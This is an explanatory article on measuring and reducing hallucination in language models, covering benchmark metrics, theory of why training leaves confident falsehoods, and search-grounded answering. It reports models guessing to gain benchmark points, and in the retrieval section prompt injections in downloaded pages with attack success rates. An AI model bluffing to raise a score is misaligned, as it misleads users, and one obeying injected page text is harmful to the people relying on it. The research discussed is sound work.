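# Whether human feedback and external verification reduce hallucination in language models

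## What a hallucination is and how a reduction is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to follow the words so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their writing is equally smooth whether it is right or wrong, so a user who does not already know the answer often cannot tell the difference. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Examples include an invented court ruling with a convincing case name and a wrong dose in a summary of a patient's record.

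Developers try to reduce hallucinations by using information from outside the model. They give it documents to read, train it on people's judgements of its answers, or have a person or program check the answers afterwards. To measure whether these methods work, researchers must first decide what to count, and published "hallucination rates" differ in what they count.

### What counts as a hallucination

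Hallucination is only one of several faults that produce false answers. Suppose a user asks when the railway station in a small town opened, and the true answer is 1871. A model that has not reliably learned the date but answers "1868" anyway has hallucinated. A model that lies has the right date available and gives the wrong one in order to mislead. Both answers read the same, so telling them apart takes evidence about the model's internal workings or its behaviour on other occasions. If the model has the right date but calculates that the station turned 140 in 2021, instead of 150, the error is in its reasoning. If the model describes the station as open because its training text ended before the station closed, the answer is out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, explicitly excludes such answers from its definition of hallucination. If a web search returned a page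 about another station with the same name, and the model reported that page correctly, the search is at fault.

All five faults mislead the user, and a test that only compares the answer with a reference answer cannot tell them apart. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because giving the model a newer document corrects an outdated fact but doesn't prevent a lie.

In the two main types of hallucination, a model contradicts either the text it was given or facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. In the second, a model claims that the "Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885, though no such animal existed.

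The literature has two pairs of names for this division, which do not quite match. The first pair is factuality and faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" only for text that conflicts with knowledge of the world, and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that departs from the prompt. The second pair is intrinsic and extrinsic. In the older usage, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. The addition may well be true. For example, a summary of an article about Paris might add a true statement about the Seine that is not in the article. If it instead adds "the largest rainforest in Europe", an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025),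 the addition is both missing from the source and false.

*HalluLens* redefines the extrinsic type again, as text inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has not hallucinated. The definition is attractive because it separates the model's failures from those of its sources. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes the same position because factuality requires an outside reference, while hallucination can be defined internally. However, a myth is as harmful as an invention to someone who relies on the answer, and remedies that bring in outside information are meant to catch both. The broader definition, false or unsupported text, is therefore more useful here.

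The two types also differ in how they can be detected. A program can often detect a contradiction with a supplied text by comparing the model's output with that text. *Theoretical Foundations* notes that detecting a false statement about the world often requires outside knowledge. What counts as a hallucination also depends on the task, since an invented city in a short story would not be one.

### Where outside information can enter

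Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next piece of text. The model picks up many facts this way, along with errors and fiction. According to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), it has no explicit mechanism for telling these from truth. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, answers questions and sometimes declines to answer.

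Human feedback is used in post-training. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then use its scores to train the language model further. Retrieval usually happens while the assistant is in use. Software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the text that the model reads before answering.

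Outside information can enter at three points. During training, feedback can change what the model tends to write and how readily it declines to answer. Before the model answers, sources can supply facts it lacks. After the model answers, a verifier can correct or block the answer. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a person, a program, a search-based checker or another model. The check is external if it uses information that the answering model did not have, so a model rereading its own answer does not count.

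Hallucinations can be reduced by giving the model a source, which can correct a wrong answer, or by blocking doubtful answers, which withholds wrong answers without correcting them and sometimes withholds right ones too. Any measure of the reduction has to count corrected answers, withheld wrong answers and withheld right answers separately.

### Four grades and several rates

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tests a model on difficult factual questions without giving it documents or a search tool. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. A second model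 then grades each reply.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a reliable source, the response counts as not attempted, or an abstention.

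Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The measures are then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Abstention rate = a / (c + p + i + a).
- Share of false answers = i / (c + p + i + a), the wrong answers out of all questions.
- AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the wrong answers out of all replies that are not correct.
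- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Among the remaining questions, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it did not know. This is a reasonable measure of bluffing, but it gives little indication of how many falsehoods a user will encounter.

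The current version of the test dates from October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores directly with the older ones. By December 2026 the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting, which allows the most reasoning before an answer. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score 67. Since the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, about 12 answers in 100 were wrong. The model failed to answer 21 in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate comes to 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are whole numbers, so the exact rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

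The lowest hallucination rate on the same page is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. Argon is easier to compare because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives both its accuracy, 48%, and its net score, 46, which imply about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. The same article gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which imply an accuracy of about 65% and about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions.

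| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Wrong, out of non-correct replies | Wrong, out of correct plus wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | none given | 0 |

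Argon hallucinates less than Fable on every count of wrong answers, but it also leaves unanswered many questions that Fable gets right. Whether Fable or Opus hallucinates less depends on the measure. Opus has the lower hallucination rate, but it gives about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Fable gives 12. Fable's rate is higher because the rate is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers, and Fable has fewer failures overall.

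Press reports often misstate what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presented Carbon's figure as the share of all factual questions on which the model hallucinates, but it is the share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. If Carbon gets about half the questions right at the setting that produced this figure, as Argon does, wrong answers make up only about 2% of the total. Voss also compared the figure with a 3.3% rate for the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. That rate comes from a leaderboard for summaries, which is a different task, so the two percentages cannot show which model is more reliable. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, ran a headline that called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. This is true of the benchmark's hallucination rate at the medium setting, but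 at the high setting Carbon's rate was 11%, which is higher than Argon's.

### False answers and lost true answers

The last row of the table shows why a count of false answers is not enough on its own. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own metric. Such a model would have scored 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. Real models can have hallucination rates close to zero too. In an earlier snapshot of the benchmark from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only about one in a hundred wrongly, but this rate doesn't measure how many it got right.

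Accuracy alone misleads in the opposite direction. A test that counts only right answers doesn't penalize wild guesses, which are occasionally correct, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing more, even though it also produces more false statements.

Suppose a model gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is 30/40, or 75%. Now compare three remedies, each of which cuts the wrong answers from 30 to 10:

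- Better sources turn 20 wrong answers into right ones. The model now has 80 right and 10 wrong, and its rate is 10/20, or 50%.
- A precise filter turns 20 wrong answers into abstentions and leaves the right ones alone. The rate is 10/40, or 25%.
- A crude filter turns the same 20 wrong answers into abstentions and suppresses 25 right ones with them. The rate is 10/65, or about 15%.

Ranked by hallucination rate, the crude filter comes first and the better sources come last, although users would prefer the better sources. Ranked by the share of false answers, all three tie at 10%. The ranking makes sense only when true answers are counted too. A trial of any remedy should therefore report how many false answers it removed and how many true answers were lost, using the same questions and the same model before and after.

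How to weigh wrong answers against right ones depends on the use. The net score weights them equally, but that is a choice. Suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good. Per 100 questions, Fable then scores 79 − 12k and Argon 48 − 2k, and the two are level when k is about 3. Fable is the better choice for someone drafting quiz questions who will look everything up anyway, and Argon for someone for whom one false statement undoes the good of ten true ones. When k is above 24, even Argon does more harm than good, and a model that always abstains scores best. The test used deliberately hard questions, so these thresholds would shift with easier ones.

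The same trade-off appears within one family of models. From Argon to Carbon, both at the high setting, accuracy rose from 48% to 58%, but wrong answers also rose, from about 2 in 100 to between 4 and 5. Whether this counts as progress on hallucination depends on the value of k. Artificial Analysis' net score rose from 46 to 54.

A reported reduction also depends on the test's access to search, its unit of counting and its instructions. AA-Omniscience allows no search, so it cannot measure the effect of remedies that supply sources. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has separate tests for answers grounded in a supplied text, recall from the model's own parameters and questions that call for search, and results on these tests can change by different amounts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate fell by 55% on the search test and 35% on the recall test from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini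 3 Pro. The unit of counting matters most clearly for long answers. If two of an essay's 40 claims are false, 5% of its claims are hallucinations, but a count by answers marks the whole essay as a failure. AA-Omniscience also tells models to abstain when unsure. Few people give that instruction in daily use, so a model may answer when unsure more often than it does in the test.

### Calibration

Besides choosing whether to answer or abstain, a model can state how confident it is in what it writes. For example, the standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, an exam of 1,000 expert-level questions, requests a confidence score with every answer. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the model's statements are true. To measure it, a tester gathers all the answers that a model gave with, say, 90% confidence and counts how many were right. The model is well calibrated at that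 level if 90 in 100 were right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 were.

A perfectly calibrated model can still make errors. Of the answers it gives at 60% confidence, 40% are false, although the user can see that risk from the score. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores do not help the user decide which answers to check.

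A developer can reduce false answers by having the model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, but this also removes some true answers. If confidence tends to be higher on true answers than on false ones, the threshold can remove many false answers and few true ones. Otherwise, raising the threshold removes both in roughly equal proportion, and the only way to do better is to bring in information that the model does not have.

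## Why training alone leaves confident falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives two reasons why language models still invent facts after reading a lot of accurate text. The first is that pretraining produces such errors even when the text contains none. The second is that the tests developers use to judge their models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

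### The Is-It-Valid problem

The first argument compares writing a statement with judging whether a finished one is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that writes only valid statements can in effect tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model will write some invalid statements where the two are hard to tell apart.

The proof divides all plausible texts of some kind into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The base model, the text predictor that pretraining produces, gives each text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, which favours the model.

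The sorting test is a mixture. Half of it consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half of errors picked at random from E. The model itself does the sorting: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Write err_IIV for the share of the mixture that this procedure gets wrong. Then

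err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, the sorter wrongly accepts it. This adds 1/(2|E|) to err_IIV, because that is the error's share of the mixture, but it adds more than twice as much to err, because the model writes the error with a probability above 1/|E|. The sorter can also wrongly reject valid texts that the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text. If the model reproduces the general make-up of that text, about 30% of what it writes will also consist of texts with probabilities this low. Very little of this can be valid, since |V| texts with a probability of at most 1/|E| each add up to at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of it is error.

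The bound is useful when the two subtracted terms are small. The term |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid replies to errors, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no question, the term is so large that the bound is uninformative, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

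The other term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the line and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the line, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and pretraining favors any such improvement. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration, but it measures how often the model writes certain texts, not how confident the model says it is in an answer.

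Two extreme models illustrate the bound. The first has no information about birthdays, never abstains and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the sorter's threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every correct date and is wrong on half the mixture. With one valid reply per question and δ at zero, the bound gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365. The second model shows that a base model can avoid errors, but only if its output stops resembling its training text. It replies "I don't know" to everything and never errs, but if the training text always gives a date, δ is 1, because the model's whole output is a reply that never occurs in that text.

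The comparison also explains why models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns, so correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, because models of this type process text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

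### Facts that appear once

A model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's, so it has no basis for an answer unless its training text contained the date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model lacks that basis using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new.

If the training text contains ten statements of birthdays, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people, then two of the ten are singletons and the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same kind of source should concern people who are new to the model. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is the same for ten million.) A calibrated base model gives dates for the new people too, and 364 times in 365 the date is wrong. So if 20%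 of birthday facts appear once in training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Most of the errors fall on facts that the training text left out altogether. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing. A model may well have memorized a date that appeared only once in the text.

With N training statements, the full result holds with at least 99% probability:

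err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million statements about birthdays, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, minus δ. With one million statements it is about 8%, because the third term alone subtracts 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method achieves an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so the estimate is close to exact in this simplified setting.

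*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier version of the theorem that left out questions and abstentions. Adding them rules out an obvious remedy, which is to put many examples of "I don't know" into the training text. A base model learns to abstain on questions that the writers of that text couldn't answer, which differ from the questions the model itself can't answer.

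The relationship between the singleton rate and errors fits the contrast between capitals and birthdays in real models. Texts mention the capital of France constantly, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship. Invented references fit less well. The web mentions most publications several times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The singleton rate is therefore a lower bound on a base model's error rate, which can be much higher. Post-training can also push the error rate below that bound, since it need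 not keep the model close to its training text.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give points only for right answers, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could still lead to a lower score for admitting ignorance than for a fair answer that contains factual errors.

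Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with the instruction to make a best guess.

| SimpleQA, % of questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

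In the ordinary test, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The lower rows show that o4-mini doesn't know more, because GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead when both models guess. GPT-5-mini's caution in the ordinary test led to about 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 6 fewer right ones. Most users would accept that trade, but it lowers the accuracy score.

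The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability q can expect

q − (1 − q) × L

from answering. This is above zero when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t), because L/(1 + L) then equals t. For t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, for t = 0.75 it costs 3, and for t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle figure as 2.) At a cost of 3, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the case t = 0.5.

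Several school examinations have penalized wrong answers. The new part is telling the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain in a clinic. Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects the value of a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. In another run, the researchers told the models in each question that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty per error. The safeguard then raised every model's score. Rescaled so that an abstention counts 0 and an error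 −1, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

The same experiment showed a limit to instructions. Telling a model the scoring rule does not help if the model misjudges how likely it is to be wrong. When the promised reward for abstaining was 0.75 or 0.9 points, equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models without the safeguard had rescaled scores below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

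The evidence for an incentive to guess is stronger than the evidence for its effect on models. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests favour guessing and that developers consult those tests when choosing between models. They did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results, though a developer can use their proposed rule as a training reward. That rule also needs a confidence threshold, which ordinary users seldom state.

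### A default refusal and what switches it off

Post-training does teach models to abstain on some questions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer, and is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Another group responds to familiar names and suppresses the first.

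The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the "known entity" features for Jordan suppress the refusal. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can find no record of him. After the researchers switched on the known-entity features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport more or less at random.

The researchers found the same mechanism behind a real hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, although the model evidently lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers turned the known-entity features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with a subject is a reasonable guide to whether one knows a particular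 fact about it, but it fails in cases like this, where the user also has little reason to suspect an error.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in another model and used them to make it refuse to answer questions about known subjects and invent facts about unknown ones. They identified the features with a tool trained on the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned in pretraining.

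The Anthropic account is partial. It rests on a few prompts in one model, and the researchers often had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect. Switching on the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not produce a refusal.

### What a judge of errors adds

Pretraining gives a model examples of what people write, but no list of false statements to avoid. Several theoretical results describe what changes when a learner can also find out that particular statements are wrong.

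*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that sees random valid examples and can also ask an oracle whether any text is invalid. The oracle could be a person or a program, such as a compiler that rejects badly formed mathematical formulas. The learner has to balance coverage (giving good probability to the valid texts that actually occur) against validity (almost never producing an invalid text).

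Their method works in rounds:

1. Fit the best available model that produces none of the errors found so far.
2. Generate samples from it and submit them to the oracle.
3. If all are valid, stop. Otherwise add the invalid ones to the list of errors and start again.

If the method finds no clean model after a set number of rounds, it picks one of the earlier models at random and filters that model's output. A text passes the filter only if some later model in the sequence could also have produced it. Otherwise, the system outputs a text known to be valid.

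Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem if it must return a model from the family it started with, because the one good model can be hard to find among many bad ones. A polynomial number is enough if the learner may return a filtered combination instead. This gives some support to pairing a model with a check rather than searching for a model that needs none.

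The guarantee is far from practical. It assumes an oracle that never errs and a subroutine that finds the best model avoiding a given list of errors, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. The number of queries also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 11 billion, and the other factors multiply it. That many queries suffice in the worst case, and real learning may need far fewer, but human judges could not answer so many.

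A second line of work concerns what is possible with unlimited time and computing power. Suppose all plausible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world every statement is true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. An adversary shows a learner the true statements of its world one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears.

Producing true statements is easy here, because a generator that never repeats itself makes at most one mistake. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved something similar in 2024 for any countable list of possible worlds, which they call languages. A generator can reach a point after which every new statement it produces is true, but it may lose breadth. If number 17 hasn't appeared yet, a generator that tries to cover all the true statements must decide whether to include it without knowing whether it is false or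 true but yet to appear. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask the same kind of question about detection. Their detector is given true statements and can check whether a model can produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model ever produces a false one.

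Suppose the model can produce every statement in the numbered example. The adversary holds back statement 1 and shows the others. A working detector must eventually raise an alarm, since statement 1 may be false. The adversary then reveals statement 1, holds back another and waits for the next alarm. If that alarm never comes, the detector has missed a false statement. If an alarm comes every time, the adversary eventually shows every statement to be true, and the detector keeps raising false alarms forever.

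Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from true examples alone is possible only for collections of worlds in which a learner could work out exactly which world it is in. Dana Angluin characterized these collections in 1980, and few qualify. If the detector also receives statements that an expert has marked false, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector keeps a list of these statements and checks whether the model can produce any of them. If the model does produce falsehoods, one will eventually appear on the list.

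They conclude that expert feedback is essential, and they take this as support for training on human feedback. The theorem supports a narrower claim, because it requires correct labels showing which statements are false. People who choose the answer they prefer from a pair don't provide such labels, since both answers might be false, or the preferred one might be. The theorem also puts no limit on how many labels the detector needs. The detector classifies a whole model rather than the individual answer a user wants checked. Real models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it would nearly always classify them as hallucinating.

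The negative result also depends on cases where one possible set of truths can contain another, so that a statement missing from the training data may be true or false. That can't happen where each question has exactly one right answer. For example, a reliable document that gives someone's birthday also rules out the other 364 dates, so it has the same effect as labelling those dates as errors. But a collection of genuine court rulings doesn't show whether the court issued another one, unless the collection is known to be complete.

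### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used the theory of computation in 2024 to argue that hallucination in language models is unavoidable under certain assumptions, and articles in the press have also called it unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, rejects this claim because models can abstain when uncertain. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

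The example is sound and compatible with the bounds, which apply to models that match the text they learned from. The database program is not designed to do that. But the program answers very few questions, and the practical dispute is about how much a model has to give up to avoid falsehoods.

In the birthday setting, a model with perfect memory could give every birthday in its training data and abstain on the rest, losing only the one guess in 365 that happens to be right. The singleton theorem doesn't rule this out, but real models don't keep an accurate record of what they have learned. The Karpathy example shows one way the signal goes wrong, and the negative scores of the four models in the *Nature* paper show that the problem was still large in late 2025. Greater knowledge doesn't automatically solve it. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a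 question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be.

Even a model that always abstained when it didn't know the answer would still be unable to give birthdays missing from its training data. It would need outside information, and the most direct way to provide that is to let the model search for it. But Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to bluff, because a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search is inconclusive.

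## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Retrieval can supply facts that a model's training text left out, so the model can answer a question about an obscure birthday from a document rather than from memory. Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research named the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. Grounding is the stricter aim of tying each claim to a source that supports it. Retrieving the right document doesn't guarantee grounding, because the model still has to use the relevant passage, report it correctly and cite the right source.

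### From question to cited answer

Suppose again that a user asks when a small town's railway station opened, and that the answer, 1871, appears in a local history on the web. A search assistant must do five things before the user sees a cited answer.

Before writing a query, the model usually has to decide whether to search at all, and a model that is overconfident in its memory may skip the search when it most needs one. If it does search, a poor query can return the wrong pages. When several towns share a name and the query leaves out the county, the search engine may return pages about another town's station. If the user asks why the station closed in 1950, when it never closed, a query built on that premise will return pages about other closures.

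Software then sends the query to a search engine or database and downloads some of the results. The page with the answer may be behind a paywall or in a file format that the software can't open. Sometimes the search tool fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a task requiring search while the tool is unavailable and measures how often the model fails to acknowledge the problem. Downloaded pages can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions written to hijack the model. On a set of these attacks from the testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated success rate across 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks aimed at harmful actions such as data theft, but a hostile page could also use prompt injection to plant a false answer.

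The local history may run to 300 pages, so the software has to select passages. Many systems cut documents into blocks and use a second model to turn each block and the question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and the software gives the language model the blocks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A block can be close in subject without containing the answer. A paragraph on the opening of a new station building in 1903 may rank above a passing remark that trains first called at the town in 1871.

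The model writes its answer from the selected passages. It can misread a date, combine facts about two stations, or repeat something it learned in training that a passage contradicts. Last, it adds citations, which may link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim or name a source the model never retrieved.

These risks compound. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all five would succeed only about 77% of the time. A system can recover by searching again, but only if the model detects that something is missing.

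### WebGPT and GopherCite

In 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that typed commands to search the web, open results, scroll and copy passages, and then wrote answers from the passages it had collected. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task for it, and 69% of the time over the forum's top-voted answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model might choose sources that judges would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

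GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2022, had to back its answers with word-for-word quotations. The software let it quote only text that was in the documents, so it couldn't invent a quotation, though it could still choose a poor one. Judges found its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on factual search questions and 67% of the time on questions from Reddit. When GopherCite declined the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80% of the answers it gave. For every 100 factual questions, declining avoided about 13 bad answers but lost about 20 good ones. For every 100 Reddit questions, it avoided about 20 bad answers and lost about 13 good ones.

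Support and truth can also come apart. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

### Questions that search nearly solves

Search works best when a question has one short answer that many web pages state plainly. One example is SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiments. Without browsing, GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, according to OpenAI's system card of August 2025. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's accuracy with web search as 95.1%. Search therefore cut wrong answers from 40 per 100 questions to at most 5, by turning wrong answers into right ones instead of suppressing doubtful ones. The test has little room left to measure further progress, because about 3% of its reference answers are thought to be faulty.

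Search has less to correct in long answers on familiar subjects. LongFact tests detailed answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore tests biographies. OpenAI ran five models on these tests with browsing on, including GPT-5-thinking and the older o3, and measured hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7%. But Fan and colleagues point out that the GPT-5 family could reach about 1% on LongFact without browsing. The web covers these topics so well that the models had already learned most of the relevant facts.

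Search tools have since become better at finding hard-to-find facts. BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers take persistent searching to find. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of them correctly. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reports 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, a model can get full marks on a BrowseComp question by giving one correct name or date, so the test shows little about whether a page of cited prose matches its sources.

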